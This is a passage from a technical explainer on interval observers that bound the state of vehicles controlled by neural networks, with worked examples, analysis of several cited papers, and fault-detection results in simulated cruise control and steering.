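4. If A − LC has no negative entries, multiplying it by a non-negative error gives a non-negative result. Both errors are therefore non-negative at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step.

The proof holds for any number of steps and does not require the noise to be random or independent between readings. If the command or another term is also uncertain, the monitor replaces it with its worst case in the same way.

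The condition on A − LC is strict, and the ordinary observer above violates it. With gains of 1 and 2.5, the matrix has the rows (0, 0.1) and (−2.5, 1). Suppose the upper position bound is 1 metre too high and the upper speed bound is exactly right. The sensor returns a position 1 metre below the bound, so the observer lowers the upper speed bound by 2.5 metres per second, which puts it 2.5 metres per second below the true speed. In a single estimate, this error would be acceptable because later corrections remove it, but an upper bound must never fall below the true value.

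Many models describe the state's rate of change instead of its next value. For these models the condition is weaker: only the off-diagonal entries of A − LC have to be non-negative. When one component of an error falls to zero, its own diagonal term is also zero, and the other terms can only push it up or leave it unchanged, so it cannot become negative. Engineers call this kind of matrix a Metzler matrix and the system it describes cooperative.

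A computer runs such an observer in small time steps, and large steps can destroy the guarantee. With the simplest method, a step of length h turns a diagonal entry of −17 into 1 − 17h, which is negative if h exceeds about 0.06 seconds. A continuous-time proof therefore doesn't automatically cover a monitor that updates ten times per second.

### Sound bounds can still be useless

Soundness does not limit the interval width. A monitor that always put the car's speed between minus and plus a million metres per second would be sound. Subtracting the lower bound's equation from the upper one's gives the width δ = x_hi − x_lo:

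δ' = (A − LC)δ + (d_hi − d_lo).

The measurement y drops out of the interval's width because even a surprising measurement moves both bounds by the same amount. In this linear observer with known commands, engineers can therefore calculate every future width before the vehicle moves.

The widths settle at finite values if the spectral radius of A − LC, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Repeated multiplication then shrinks any starting width towards zero, leaving only the effect of recent noise and disturbances. If the spectral radius is slightly larger than 1, the widths generally grow without limit. A width that grows by 5% per step is more than 130 times as large after 100 steps, or ten seconds, although the interval still contains the true state. In continuous time, the matching condition is that every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which makes the matrix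 Hurwitz.

The gain L therefore has to meet two largely unrelated requirements, one on the signs of the entries of A − LC and the other on its eigenvalues.

### A vehicle with no suitable gain

For the vehicle with constant speed, no gain meets both requirements. Call the gain a for the position and b for the speed. The matrix A − LC has the rows

(1 − a, 0.1) and (−b, 1).

The gain cannot change the 1 in the lower right corner, because the sensor doesn't measure speed. If no entry is negative, b must be zero or less. The width of the speed interval at the next step is then its current width plus nonnegative terms, so the interval cannot shrink.

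Any non-negative matrix M with a 1 on its diagonal also has a spectral radius of at least 1. When M is multiplied by itself, the matching diagonal entry of the product is 1 × 1 plus other non-negative products, so it is at least 1. The same holds for every power of M, so the powers never shrink to zero, as they would if the spectral radius were below 1.

Without any disturbance, a speed interval that starts 2 metres per second wide stays at least that wide. If an unknown disturbance w, whose bounds are 0.02 metres per second apart, acts on the speed at each step, the interval widens by at least 0.2 metres per second every second. After a minute, it is at least 14 metres per second wide.

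The position readings do contain enough information to bound the speed. Suppose each reading fixes the true position within an interval 0.1 metres wide. Two readings taken ten seconds apart then fix the distance travelled to within 0.2 metres, and a constant speed to within 0.02 metres per second. The state is observable, meaning that the measurements and known inputs over time are enough to work it out. An ordinary observer does this by using the position readings to correct its speed estimate, but that correction requires a positive b, which the sign condition forbids.

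Now add strong drag, so that the vehicle keeps only 80% of its speed at each step:

p' = p + 0.1v, v' = 0.8v + w.

The width of w is again 0.02, the width of the sensor noise is 0.1 metres, and the gain is 0.5 for the position and 0 for the speed. The rows of A − LC are now (0.5, 0.1) and (0, 0.8). The bounds are sound because no entry is negative, and their widths settle because the eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.8, are both below 1.

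One update shows how the calculation works. Suppose the position lies between 10.0 and 10.3 metres, the speed lies between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, and the sensor returns 10.2 metres with an error of at most 0.05 either way. The new position bounds are

upper: 0.5 × 10.3 + 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 10.2 + 0.025 = 10.395

lower: 0.5 × 10.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 10.2 − 0.025 = 10.175

The last term is the worst effect of the noise after the gain has halved it. The interval has narrowed from 0.3 to 0.22 metres.

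The final widths follow from setting the next width equal to the present one. For the speed,

δ_v = 0.8δ_v + 0.02, so δ_v = 0.1 metres per second.

For the position,

δ_p = 0.5δ_p + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1, so δ_p = 0.12 metres.

If both intervals start with a width of 2, they narrow as follows:

| Time | Position width | Speed width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 2.00 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.37 m | 0.72 m/s |
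| 1 s | 0.19 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.13 m | 0.12 m/s |
| 3 s | 0.12 m | 0.10 m/s |

A single reading already fixes the position within 0.1 metres, which is better than the observer's 0.12, so it makes sense for a monitor to use the overlap of the two intervals. A position gain of 1 would reduce the observer's width only to 0.11. The speed bound is more useful, since no sensor measures speed. But with a speed gain of zero, the measurements don't affect that bound, which narrows only because drag reduces the effect of the vehicle's earlier speed on its current speed.

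The drag in this example is also far stronger than a car's. A coasting car might keep 99.9% of its speed over a tenth of a second. The speed width would then settle at 0.02 / 0.001 = 20 metres per second, which is too wide for most purposes. The simplest fix is to add a speedometer. The gain can then directly reduce the 1 in the lower right corner, which removes the conflict.

### Changing the coordinates

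Mazenc and Bernard (2011), in *Interval observers for linear time-invariant systems with disturbances*, write that most systems are not cooperative and call this "the main limitation of the interval observer theory". The usual remedy is to bound combinations of the state variables instead of the variables themselves. *Synthesis of Interval Observers for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) uses this approach when no gain gives both non-negative errors and stability in the original coordinates. It defines z = Sx, with an invertible matrix S, and builds the observer for z.

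This works for the vehicle without drag. Choose a gain of 0.7 for the position and 1 for the speed. The rows of A − LC are (0.3, 0.1) and (−1, 1), so one entry is negative, but the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.8. Now define

z₁ = 5p − v and z₂ = 2p − v.

Without noise and disturbances, an error in z₁ halves at each step, an error in z₂ shrinks by a fifth, and neither affects the other. The matrix for z has 0.5 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it meets both requirements.

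The monitor bounds z₁ and z₂, then converts these bounds to position and speed using p = (z₁ − z₂)/3 and v = (2z₁ − 5z₂)/3. With the same noise and disturbance as before, the widths of the z₁ and z₂ intervals settle at 0.54 and 0.30. The position interval is then (0.54 + 0.30)/3 = 0.28 metres wide, and the speed interval is (2 × 0.54 + 5 × 0.30)/3 = 0.86 metres per second wide. The speed interval is fairly wide, but it stays that size, while in the original coordinates it grew by at least 0.2 metres per second every second.

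Converting the bounds on z back to bounds on p and v loses some precision, because separate intervals for p and v do not show which values can occur together. Position and speed are both highest when z₁ is at its maximum and z₂ at its minimum, but the lowest speed needs the opposite combination, so the highest position and the lowest speed cannot occur together. A monitor that checks a combination of p and v, such as the stopping point, can avoid some of this loss by using the bounds on z.

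An upper bound cannot follow an error that swings between positive and negative without crossing the true value, so oscillating errors need a different treatment. With two state variables, a fixed change of coordinates can never make an oscillating system cooperative. A cooperative system's matrix, with rows (a, b) and (c, d), has non-negative b and c. Then (a − d)² + 4bc cannot be negative, so the eigenvalues are real. An oscillating system has complex eigenvalues, and a fixed change of coordinates leaves them unchanged.

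Mazenc and Bernard solve this by rotating the coordinates at the same rate as the oscillation. In these coordinates, the error decays without oscillating. In their three-variable example, two variables oscillate as they decay, and the coordinates complete a turn about every three seconds. They prove that such a transformation exists for any continuous-time linear system whose matrix is constant and stable.

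This also lets engineers handle the two requirements separately. For an observable plant, they can first choose a gain that makes the ordinary observer's error shrink, without worrying about signs. They can then bound that error in suitable coordinates and add the bounds to the estimate. The bounds again widen somewhat when the monitor converts them back to the original coordinates. For example, a square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box with sides 41% longer.

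*Systematic interval observer design for linear systems* (2024) instead computes a fixed transformation in advance for an observable plant. The engineers choose a convenient matrix M for the new coordinates, for example a diagonal one with suitable eigenvalues, and then look for a matrix T that satisfies

TA − MT = KC,

where K takes over the role of the gain. With z = Tx and no noise or disturbance, the plant's equation becomes z' = Mz + Ky, so M alone decides the signs and the stability. The vehicle example fits this pattern, with 0.5 and 0.8 as the diagonal entries of M. Mathematicians call this a Sylvester equation, and it has a unique solution if A and M have no eigenvalue in common. That solution also has to be invertible before the monitor can convert its bounds back to the original state.

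None of this removes the sign condition. The design for a network of observers in *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) also uses a Sylvester equation and still requires a matrix that is both Metzler and Hurwitz.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

The equations so far require a known command. If a neural network computes the command from the true state, the monitor has only bounds on the network's input, so it needs the range of outputs that the network could produce for any state within those bounds.

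Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, built an interval observer for this case. His plant follows

dx/dt = Ax + f(x) + Φ(x, u).

Here Φ is the neural network's contribution, u now stands for other inputs with known limits, and f collects the nonlinear effects, such as air resistance. The observer needs a lower and an upper bound for f over the current state interval. These are easy to find for air resistance, since a speed between 19 and 21 metres per second gives a squared speed between 361 and 441. For more complicated functions, Xiang assumes that the engineers already have such bounds.

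To bound the network, he splits every weight matrix W into a matrix W_pos that keeps the positive weights and a matrix W_neg that keeps the negative ones, with zeros in the empty places. A positive weight gives its lowest result when its input is lowest, and a negative weight gives its lowest result when its input is highest. For a layer with inputs between h_lo and h_hi, offsets b and activation function φ, the output bounds are therefore

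lower: φ(W_pos h_lo + W_neg h_hi + b)

upper: φ(W_pos h_hi + W_neg h_lo + b)

If a neuron computes 2r − 3s + 1, with r between 1 and 2 and s between 0 and 1, its lowest possible value before activation is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 1 = 0, and its highest is 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 + 1 = 5. Common activation functions never decrease as their input rises, so applying one to 0 and 5 gives the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's output.

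The bounds of one layer become the inputs of the next, until the output. Xiang treats the two chains of calculations as two auxiliary networks, one for each bound, although each layer of one needs results from the other. They need no training because their weights come directly from the original network. Evaluating both takes about as much computation as running the original network twice, which is little enough for a monitor. The resulting range always contains the true output, but it can be wider than necessary because the method treats the neurons in a layer as if they could vary independently.

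### Choosing the gains with linear programmes

When the network is in the control loop, a wide state interval produces a wide range of possible network outputs, which widens the state interval further. The observer gains have to counteract this widening.

Xiang first computes how strongly the network's inputs can affect its outputs. If the activation functions have a slope of at most 1, a change in an input is multiplied by at most the absolute value of each weight it passes through. Replacing every weight by its absolute value and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a matrix U that limits how much each state's interval can widen each output. Xiang obtains suitable limits by solving a linear programme, which finds the best values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Solvers handle even large linear programmes quickly.

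He then adds up all the errors of both bounds with positive weights. In most stability proofs, engineers square the errors so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel. Here the errors are never negative, so a plain weighted sum is enough, and if the sum is small, every error is small. When f is absent, the sum shrinks towards a limited size if

(A − LC + U)ᵀ q < 0 in every component,

where q is the list of weights. Nonlinear effects add a further term. Both L and q are unknown and the condition multiplies them together, which a linear programme cannot handle. Xiang therefore solves for the product of the weights and the gain and divides by the weights afterwards. Since the weights are positive, this does not change the signs of the off-diagonal entries, so the sign condition also stays linear.

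His numerical example has two state variables and a network with five hidden neurons. A sensor measures the second state variable. The rows of A are (−2, 1) and (3, −5). The programme returned gains of 0 and 12.04 for the lower bound, and 1 and 8.00 for the upper bound. For the lower bound, the rows of A − LC are (−2, 1) and (3, −17.04), so the off-diagonal entries are non-negative as required.

The published weights make it possible to check the stability condition by hand. The amplification matrix U has the rows (0.71, 2.18) and (1.19, 3.22), so A − LC + U has the rows (−1.29, 3.18) and (4.19, −13.81). With weights of 4 and 1, the two components are

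4 × (−1.29) + 4.19 ≈ −1.0 and 4 × 3.18 − 13.81 ≈ −1.1.

Both are negative, so the condition holds. The same weights work for the upper bound.

The large gain on the measured variable makes the last entry −13.81. Without this correction from the measurement, the entry would be −1.78, and no positive weights would satisfy both inequalities. The test could then not rule out that the network's amplification makes the bounds spread, even though the plant is stable without the network.

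The widths do not shrink to zero. In the example, the input u swings between −10 and 10, and the observer is given only this range, so the network's output stays uncertain. The proof guarantees that the errors end up below a limit that depends on how uncertain the inputs are, but this limit may be too large to be useful.

The condition is also harder to meet for larger networks, because the product of many layers of absolute weights can be very large. In *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) keep the two auxiliary networks and the sign conditions but analyse the activation functions with quadratic inequalities instead. They tested this method on simulated steering control.

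### Why the network can drop out of the design

Many learned controllers do not receive the true state. The cruise-control network, for example, receives the driver's settings and the sensor readings, and the monitor can receive the same values. Each auxiliary network's lower and upper inputs are then equal. Since W_pos and W_neg add up to W, both networks return exactly the command that the controller computes.

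The range of possible commands shrinks to a single number, so the amplification matrix U disappears from the stability condition and the gains depend only on the plant and the sensors. *Interval observer design of dynamical systems with neural networks* (Xiang, 2021), a shorter version of the work, calls this feature "neural-network-free". Engineers can retrain the network or replace it with a far larger one without redesigning the gains, which neither a check against the training data nor a proof about the network allows.

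If the monitor can calculate a command, the observer can treat it as a known input. The auxiliary networks are then unnecessary, since the monitor could run a copy of the controller or read the command from the controller's output. Lan and colleagues still compute a range of commands from the state bounds because they also want to use that range to detect faults.

This convenience also means that the bounds don't show whether the network's commands are safe. If the network accelerates towards the car ahead, the observer still bounds the state correctly as a collision becomes more likely. To raise an alarm, the monitor has to compare the bounds with a physical limit.

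### The cruise-control test

Xiang tested the observer on a simulated cruise-control system. The state has the same six variables as in Lan and colleagues' version, but the sensors measure only the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The observer is given only bounds on the acceleration command of the car ahead, which stays between −3 and 2 metres per second squared.

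The simulation ran for 100 seconds, and all six state variables stayed between their bounds throughout, as the proof predicts. The simulated cars obeyed the same equations as the observer, so the test could reveal a programming mistake but not a flaw in the model. Xiang shows the bounds in graphs but does not list the gains or the widths.

The equations show that nearly all of the uncertainty in this test comes from the other driver, and none from the neural network. The car's own command is known, so the interval for its own acceleration can shrink by a factor of about seven every second. The command of the car ahead is unknown, and the engineers set a range for it that is 5 metres per second squared wide. No sensor measures the resulting acceleration, and the sign condition again prevents the observer from using the measured speeds to narrow its interval. The width of that interval therefore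 cannot settle below 5, so the observer in effect returns the limits that the engineers put in.

A more serious problem is that the cars' absolute positions are not observable. If both cars were ten metres further along the road, their speeds and the gap between them would be the same, and so would every measurement. No gain can therefore correct an error that both positions share. Xiang's convergence condition requires all errors to shrink, so no gain can satisfy it for the six-state model as printed. If the position bounds start one metre either side of each car, they can never come closer than that.

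The bounds are sound even if they do not converge. The lack of convergence also matters little for safe following, which depends on the gap between the cars and not on where they are along the road. Replacing the two positions with the gap as a state variable would avoid the problem. Lan and colleagues avoid it by adding the car's own position to the measurements.

Xiang describes sensor noise as inevitable in his introduction, but his equations treat the sensors as exact. Under that assumption, some intervals can shrink to almost nothing, and then even a tiny measurement error can push a bound past the true value. Lan and colleagues' observer includes the worst-case noise and disturbance at every step, as in the proof above, so its intervals stay wide enough to cover them.

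## How tight are the bounds, and which faults do they reveal?

A sound bound is useful only if it is narrow enough to show that the car is safe or that a reading is wrong. When a neural network is in the loop, much of the bound's width can come from the method that bounds the network's output.

### Why auxiliary networks give loose bounds

Take a tiny network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Both neurons compute ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The output is their difference:

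f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output, which is the first neuron minus the second, is always 0. Now suppose the monitor has only a range for x, from 0 to 1. The auxiliary networks carry a lower and an upper bound through each layer, and they put both neurons between 0 and 1. They calculate the lowest output by subtracting the highest value of the second neuron from the lowest value of the first, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. They calculate the highest output the opposite way, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. The resulting range of −1 to 1 is too wide because the auxiliary networks don't track that both neurons depend on the same x.

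The neurons in a layer share their inputs, so their outputs are related. Bounds that ignore this relation are too wide, and the excess can grow from layer to layer because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's.

The excess shrinks with the input interval, so the bounds are loosest when the state interval is already wide. If x lies between 0 and 0.01, the auxiliary networks return −0.01 to 0.01, which may be good enough.

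### Exact ranges from mixed-integer programming

Lan and colleagues find the lowest and highest output with mixed-integer linear programming. This optimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets a variable σ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. If the neuron's input r lies between −2 and 3, its output z must satisfy

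z ≥ r, z ≥ 0, z ≤ 3σ and z ≤ r + 2(1 − σ).

With σ = 1, the first and last inequalities leave only z = r. With σ = 0, the second and third leave only z = 0. If σ is wrong, no z satisfies all the inequalities. For example, if r is 1.5 and σ is 0, z would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 0. The limits −2 and 3 come from the same arithmetic as the auxiliary networks. Loose limits may make the search take longer, but they don't change the answer.

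The solver handles all the neurons together, so it keeps the relations between them. In the example above, both neurons take x as input, so their outputs are equal in every solution, and the lowest and highest values of f are both 0.

The drawback is the number of cases, since a network with 30 neurons has 2³⁰, or about a billion, on/off patterns. Solvers rarely try them all, because they can discard groups of patterns that cannot beat the best result so far. They also don't have to try both states of a neuron whose input cannot change sign within the current interval. But in the worst case, the number of patterns to try still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

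Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, considered methods of this kind unsuitable for vehicles with limited computing power, noting that proving certain properties of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft took more than 100 hours. A year later, Lan and colleagues ran mixed-integer programmes at every time step of a simulation, in 0.006 seconds on average. The two figures are compatible because a proof before deployment has to cover a large region of inputs, while the monitor has to cover only the small region around the current state. The network in the simulation also had only 30 hidden neurons.

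The average computation takes 0.006 seconds, well within a 0.1-second step, but a monitor also needs a limit on the longest computation, which the paper doesn't give. It would be reasonable to cut the solver off at a fixed time, because a solver that stops early can still return a bound that the true optimum cannot pass. The resulting range would be looser but still sound.

Engineers can also let σ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme. If x lies between −1 and 1 in the example, the auxiliary networks again return −1 to 1, the linear programme returns −0.5 to 0.5, and the mixed-integer programme returns exactly 0.

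The exact method works for ReLU networks but not for smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. It is also exact only for the inputs it receives, so if the monitor treats gap and speed as independent when they are related, the range covers combinations that cannot occur.

### Quadratic constraints and a steering test

Wang and colleagues keep the auxiliary networks for the range and use quadratic constraints to choose the observer gains at design time. A line through any two points on the tanh curve has a slope between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by r and its output by s, then s has the same sign as r and is no larger, so

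s(r − s) ≥ 0.

This replaces the curve with a quadratic inequality, which suits a stability test based on squared errors. The researchers form a weighted sum V of the squared errors of both bounds. They look for weights and gains such that V shrinks for every neuron response that the inequality allows, apart from the effect of uncertain inputs. In continuous time the result has the form

dV/dt ≤ −εV + c,

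where ε is positive and c depends on how uncertain the inputs are. V therefore settles at or below c/ε, which can still be large.

The method has to allow for neurons with the full slope of 1. The errors then grow according to Xiang's amplification matrix U, so a design in which that growth is unstable cannot pass the quadratic test. The test's advantage over Xiang's linear programmes is therefore unclear. A limit on each neuron's input would help more. For example, if the input of a tanh neuron stays between 1 and 2, the slope is at most 0.42. Wang and colleagues don't use such limits because they want the observer to work for any input.

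The observer was tested on a simulated car travelling at 30 metres per second around a bend with a 400-metre radius. A tanh network with two hidden layers of five neurons set the steering angle. The state consisted of the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading error and the rates at which both change. All four variables stayed within their bounds throughout the ten-second simulation.

In the published model, one degree of steering changes the car's sideways acceleration by about 1.8 metres per second squared, so a steering range even a few degrees wide makes the car's motion very uncertain. The researchers limited the network's output and both of its bounds to 30 degrees either way, which is sensible but far too wide to help much on its own. The observer also received only a range for the bend's effect on sideways acceleration, from −3 to −1 metres per second squared. The true value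 was about −2.1, according to the car's data.

More importantly, however, the sensors made the test easy. They had no noise, and their four readings were enough to calculate all four state variables directly. Three of the variables each came from a single reading, and the heading error needed one subtraction. A monitor with such sensors doesn't need an observer. The researchers also didn't inject any faults, so the test shows only that the bounds worked as expected from the proof.

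### What sets the interval width

In the observer of Lan and colleagues, the earlier equation for the interval width δ gains terms for the range of commands and for nonlinear effects:

δ' = (A − LC)δ + |B|δ_f + |F|δ_g + |L|δ_n + δ_w.

Here δ_f is the width of the range of commands, δ_n the width of the noise limits and δ_w the width of the disturbance limits. The term δ_g is the uncertainty in the nonlinear effects, and F describes how those effects change the state. In the cruise-control model, these effects depend on the squared speeds. The vertical bars take the absolute value of every matrix entry, because uncertainty adds width whether a quantity raises or lowers the state.

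The car's own acceleration shows why a tight range of commands helps. In the model, the acceleration moves about 18% of the way towards the command in each 0.1-second step, and no sensor measures it. Leaving out the tiny effect of air resistance, its width follows

δ_a' = 0.82δ_a + 0.18δ_f,

so it settles at δ_f. If the range of commands is 1 metre per second squared wide, the acceleration interval ends up just as wide. This adds about 0.1 metres per second to the width of the speed interval, even if the observer relies fully on each new speed reading.

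To bound the nonlinear effects, the researchers replace each curve with straight lines above and below it. For a squared speed, the upper lines join points on the curve and the lower lines touch it from below. More lines give a tighter bound but a more complicated expression. The cruise-control test hardly challenges this approximation because, with a friction coefficient of 0.0001, the whole friction term is only 0.09 at 30 metres per second.

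A solver chooses the gain once, at design time, to minimise a number γ. Apart from the effect of the starting width, the sum of the squared widths over time is at most γ² times the sum of the squared uncertainties (an H∞ criterion). The gain must also keep every entry of A − LC non-negative, as the soundness proof requires.

The criterion treats the range of commands as an outside disturbance, but that range depends on the state interval. The criterion therefore doesn't rule out a cycle in which each widens the other. Xiang's condition accounts for this feedback. In a car, the cycle has a limit if the monitor knows that the command always stays between −3 and 2 metres per second squared, but an interval based on that full range would be of little use.

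The published design also allows for noise incorrectly. It splits the gain into two parts, for its positive and negative entries, and uses each part to add a noise margin to the bounds. The proof holds only if both parts are non-negative, but the conditions given to the solver don't require this. In Lan's earlier version, which has essentially the same conditions, the solver split a gain of 1 into 0.5 − (−0.5), so the two parts were 0.5 and −0.5. The two noise margins then cancel, and the bounds don't allow for noise. The simulations probably didn't reveal this because the noise was tiny compared with other uncertainties. Adding the requirement that both parts be non-negative corrects the mistake.

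### A verdict of "safe" or "undefined"

Lan and colleagues call the state "safe" if its whole interval lies inside the safe range, and otherwise call its safety "undefined". The table shows three intervals for the gap between two cars that must stay at least 5 metres apart.

| Interval for the gap | Verdict | What follows from the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 to 5.8 m | safe | The gap is large enough. |
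| 4.8 to 5.4 m | undefined | The gap may or may not be large enough. |
| 4.1 to 4.7 m | undefined | The gap is too small. |

The test never returns "unsafe", although it could in the last row, where the whole interval lies outside the safe range. If the bounds are sound, the true value lies outside it too. A third verdict would be useful if the fallback has several responses, such as slowing down when danger is only possible and braking hard when it is certain.

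The monitor can apply the same test to the interval predicted for the next step, which gives a little warning. Lan simulated this with a minimum gap of 5 metres and steps of 0.05 seconds. When the predicted lower bound on the gap fell to 5 metres or less, the car braked at 3 metres per second squared. It did so at around 21, 66 and 69 seconds and avoided the collision that happened without the monitor.

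So an undefined verdict can be a useful alarm, but the warning in this test was short. Braking at that rate takes slightly more than 5 metres to remove a closing speed of 5.5 metres per second, even if the brakes respond immediately. At higher closing speeds, the monitor would need to predict the stopping point, as in the runway example, instead of only the next step.

### Two tests for faults

The same bounds can reveal faults. The command test reports a fault if the actual command falls outside the range the network could produce from states within the current bounds.

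Bounding an output that the network has already computed is useful because the network may have computed it from a wrong reading. Suppose the true gap is 35 metres, but a faulty sensor returns 60, so the network accelerates. A copy of the network given the same reading would produce the same command, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault. The observer's current bounds come from the model and earlier readings, and might put the gap between 34 and 36 metres. If the network would brake for every gap in that interval, the command to accelerate is outside the output bounds and the monitor raises an alarm.

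A copy of the network is better than an interval for detecting faults that change the command after it leaves the network. The monitor can give the copy the same reading and compare its output with the command that reaches the actuators. Any difference larger than rounding error indicates a fault. Both methods need access to the command after the point where the fault changes it, and neither checks whether the brakes produce the requested force.

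An observer that can read the actual command doesn't need the range to update its state bounds. Lan and colleagues use the range for that update too, which keeps δ_f in the width equation and makes their state intervals wider than necessary.

The measurement test compares each new sensor reading with the range, including sensor noise, that the observer predicted for it one step earlier.

The measurement test can catch faults that hardly affect the command, because it doesn't depend on the network's response. For instance, when the gap is long, the cruise controller targets a set speed, so a gap reading that is several metres wrong may leave the command almost unchanged.

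A command outside its range doesn't show where the fault is, since either a bad sensor or a bad actuator can cause it. If the command is within its range but a reading isn't, Lan and colleagues conclude only that the system has some fault.

### Results in simulated cruise control

Lan and colleagues tested their observer on a car-following network with three hidden layers of 10 ReLU neurons each. Both cars started at 20 metres per second, 40 metres apart, and the observer had bounds of ±1 unit on each position, speed and acceleration. They ran the observer once with auxiliary networks and once with mixed-integer programming.

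The true values stayed within the bounds in both versions. The exact method gave much tighter intervals for the command and for the following car's speed and acceleration. The intervals for the other variables were about equally tight. The width equation predicts this, because the network's command doesn't affect the lead car and affects the following car's position only through its speed.

The researchers then added three faults, one at a time. In the table, t is the time in seconds.

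| Fault | Command test with auxiliary networks | Command test with exact range | Measurement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 sin(0.5πt) m/s² added to the command | missed | detected | not reported |
| 5 sin(0.2πt) m added to the lead car's reported position | missed | missed | detected |
| sin(0.2πt) m/s added to the lead car's reported speed | missed | missed | detected |

The tighter range made a difference only for the actuator fault. The fault's largest value is 0.3 metres per second squared, or 6% of the span from the strongest braking to the strongest acceleration. Catching it with bounds from auxiliary networks would have required a narrower state interval. But a copy of the network would have caught it more easily, because the fault acts after the network has computed the command.

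In the other two cases, the lead car was supposed to send its position and speed by radio, so the error could come from its sensors or from an attack on the radio link. Lan and colleagues attribute the failure of the command test to the network's nonlinear response. The test probably also fails because the observer uses the faulty readings to correct its bounds. The range of commands then moves with the fault, so the test detects little more than the change since the last step.

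The researchers detected both faults from the gap reading. For example, if the lead car's reported speed is 1 metre per second too high, the observer's predicted gap grows by an extra 10 centimetres in each step. The measured gap doesn't grow by that extra amount, so it soon falls outside the observer's range if the range is narrow enough.

The range was narrow partly because the test conditions were favourable. Adding the sensor readings gives the lead car's position and speed as well, so only the two accelerations were unmeasured. The noise was at most 0.001, so the sensors measured a moving car's position to within a millimetre, whereas an ordinary GPS receiver can be wrong by several metres.

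More noise would make the test much less sensitive. If each gap reading could be wrong by 20 centimetres either way, noise alone could change the difference between two successive readings by up to 40 centimetres. The position fault changes by at most 31 centimetres in one step, so a monitor that relied mainly on the previous reading could miss it. Leaving the limit at one millimetre would not help, because normal noise would cause constant false alarms.

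### How interval width limits fault detection

Lan's earlier simulation shows this limit more clearly because it included faults of different sizes. Sensors measured all six state variables every 0.05 seconds, and a constant error appeared in one of the lead car's readings.

| Faulty reading | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 m | none |
| Speed | 0.12 and 0.2 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
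| Acceleration | none | 1, 2 and −3 m/s² |

The speed results follow from the observer's limits on the lead car's acceleration, which were −3 and 2 metres per second squared. Over 0.05 seconds, the speed could fall by up to 0.15 metres per second or rise by up to 0.10. Real acceleration could therefore explain a sudden rise of 0.09 but not one of 0.12. A similar calculation gave a position interval only about two centimetres wide, so an error of 5 centimetres was easy to detect.

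Lan explains that the acceleration faults went undetected because the interval covered the full range from −3 to 2 throughout. However, the model should allow a much narrower interval, because the lead car's acceleration moves only about 10% of the way towards its command in each step. If the last reading was zero, the next true value must lie between about −0.3 and 0.2, and all three faults would be obvious. The paper doesn't list the disturbance limits it used, so the reason for the wide interval isn't clear, but the missed faults seem to come from the settings rather than a basic limit of the method.

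Some of the detected faults would also have been visible only briefly. The solver returned a gain of 1 for position, so the observer replaces its old position bounds with ones based on the latest reading. A constant position error is therefore visible only when it first appears, because by the next step the bounds have shifted by the same amount. A monitor should record such an alarm instead of clearing it as soon as the readings agree again.

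Lan also reports tighter bounds than Xiang's on a small numerical example. In his version the sensors measure both state variables, whereas in Xiang's they measured only one, so the extra measurement may explain part of the improvement.

### Newer ways to narrow the bounds

More recent designs try to avoid the sign condition on A − LC. Khajenejad and Yong (2022), in *H∞-Optimal Interval Observer Synthesis for Uncertain Nonlinear Dynamical Systems via Mixed-Monotone Decompositions*, present an observer whose bounds are sound without that constraint. For a linear plant, the idea resembles the auxiliary networks. To compute the new upper bound, the observer multiplies positive entries of A − LC by the old upper bounds and negative entries by the old lower bounds. The bounds are then sound for any gain, but the width follows

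δ' = |A − LC|δ + the uncertainty from noise and disturbances.

The width settles only if A − LC is stable when each entry is replaced by its absolute value. The new observer helps with some oscillating plants. If A − LC has the rows (0.5, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), the ordinary interval observer isn't sound, but the new one is. Without noise or disturbance, its widths shrink by at least 30% per step if both start equal. It doesn't help with the constant-speed vehicle that has only a position sensor, because the lower-right entry of A − LC is still 1.

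*Robust Output-Feedback MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Applications to Robotic Exploration* (2025) uses an observer of this kind inside a controller and proves that the observer's interval width stays bounded under a similar stability condition. *Optimal Interval Observers for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2024) also uses mixed-integer programming, but to choose the best gain at design time, so the solver can take hours without delaying the monitor.

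Other researchers replace the intervals with shapes that record how variables depend on one another. A zonotope describes a set of states as a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. In one dimension, an x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the unknown number. Subtracting x from itself gives exactly 0 because both copies contain the same e, whereas plain intervals would again return −1 to 1. Zonotopes preserve only linear relations exactly. Each new source of noise also adds a direction, so the monitor has to simplify the shape regularly to keep the computation manageable.

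*ZETA* (2025) is a MATLAB library that implements these methods for state estimation and fault diagnosis. It also supports active fault diagnosis for linear systems, in which engineers choose inputs so that a faulty system and a healthy one must produce different readings. For example, a car might brake lightly to check for a brake fault that stays within the predicted ranges during normal driving. The test itself has to be safe.

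## What can state bounds fail to detect?

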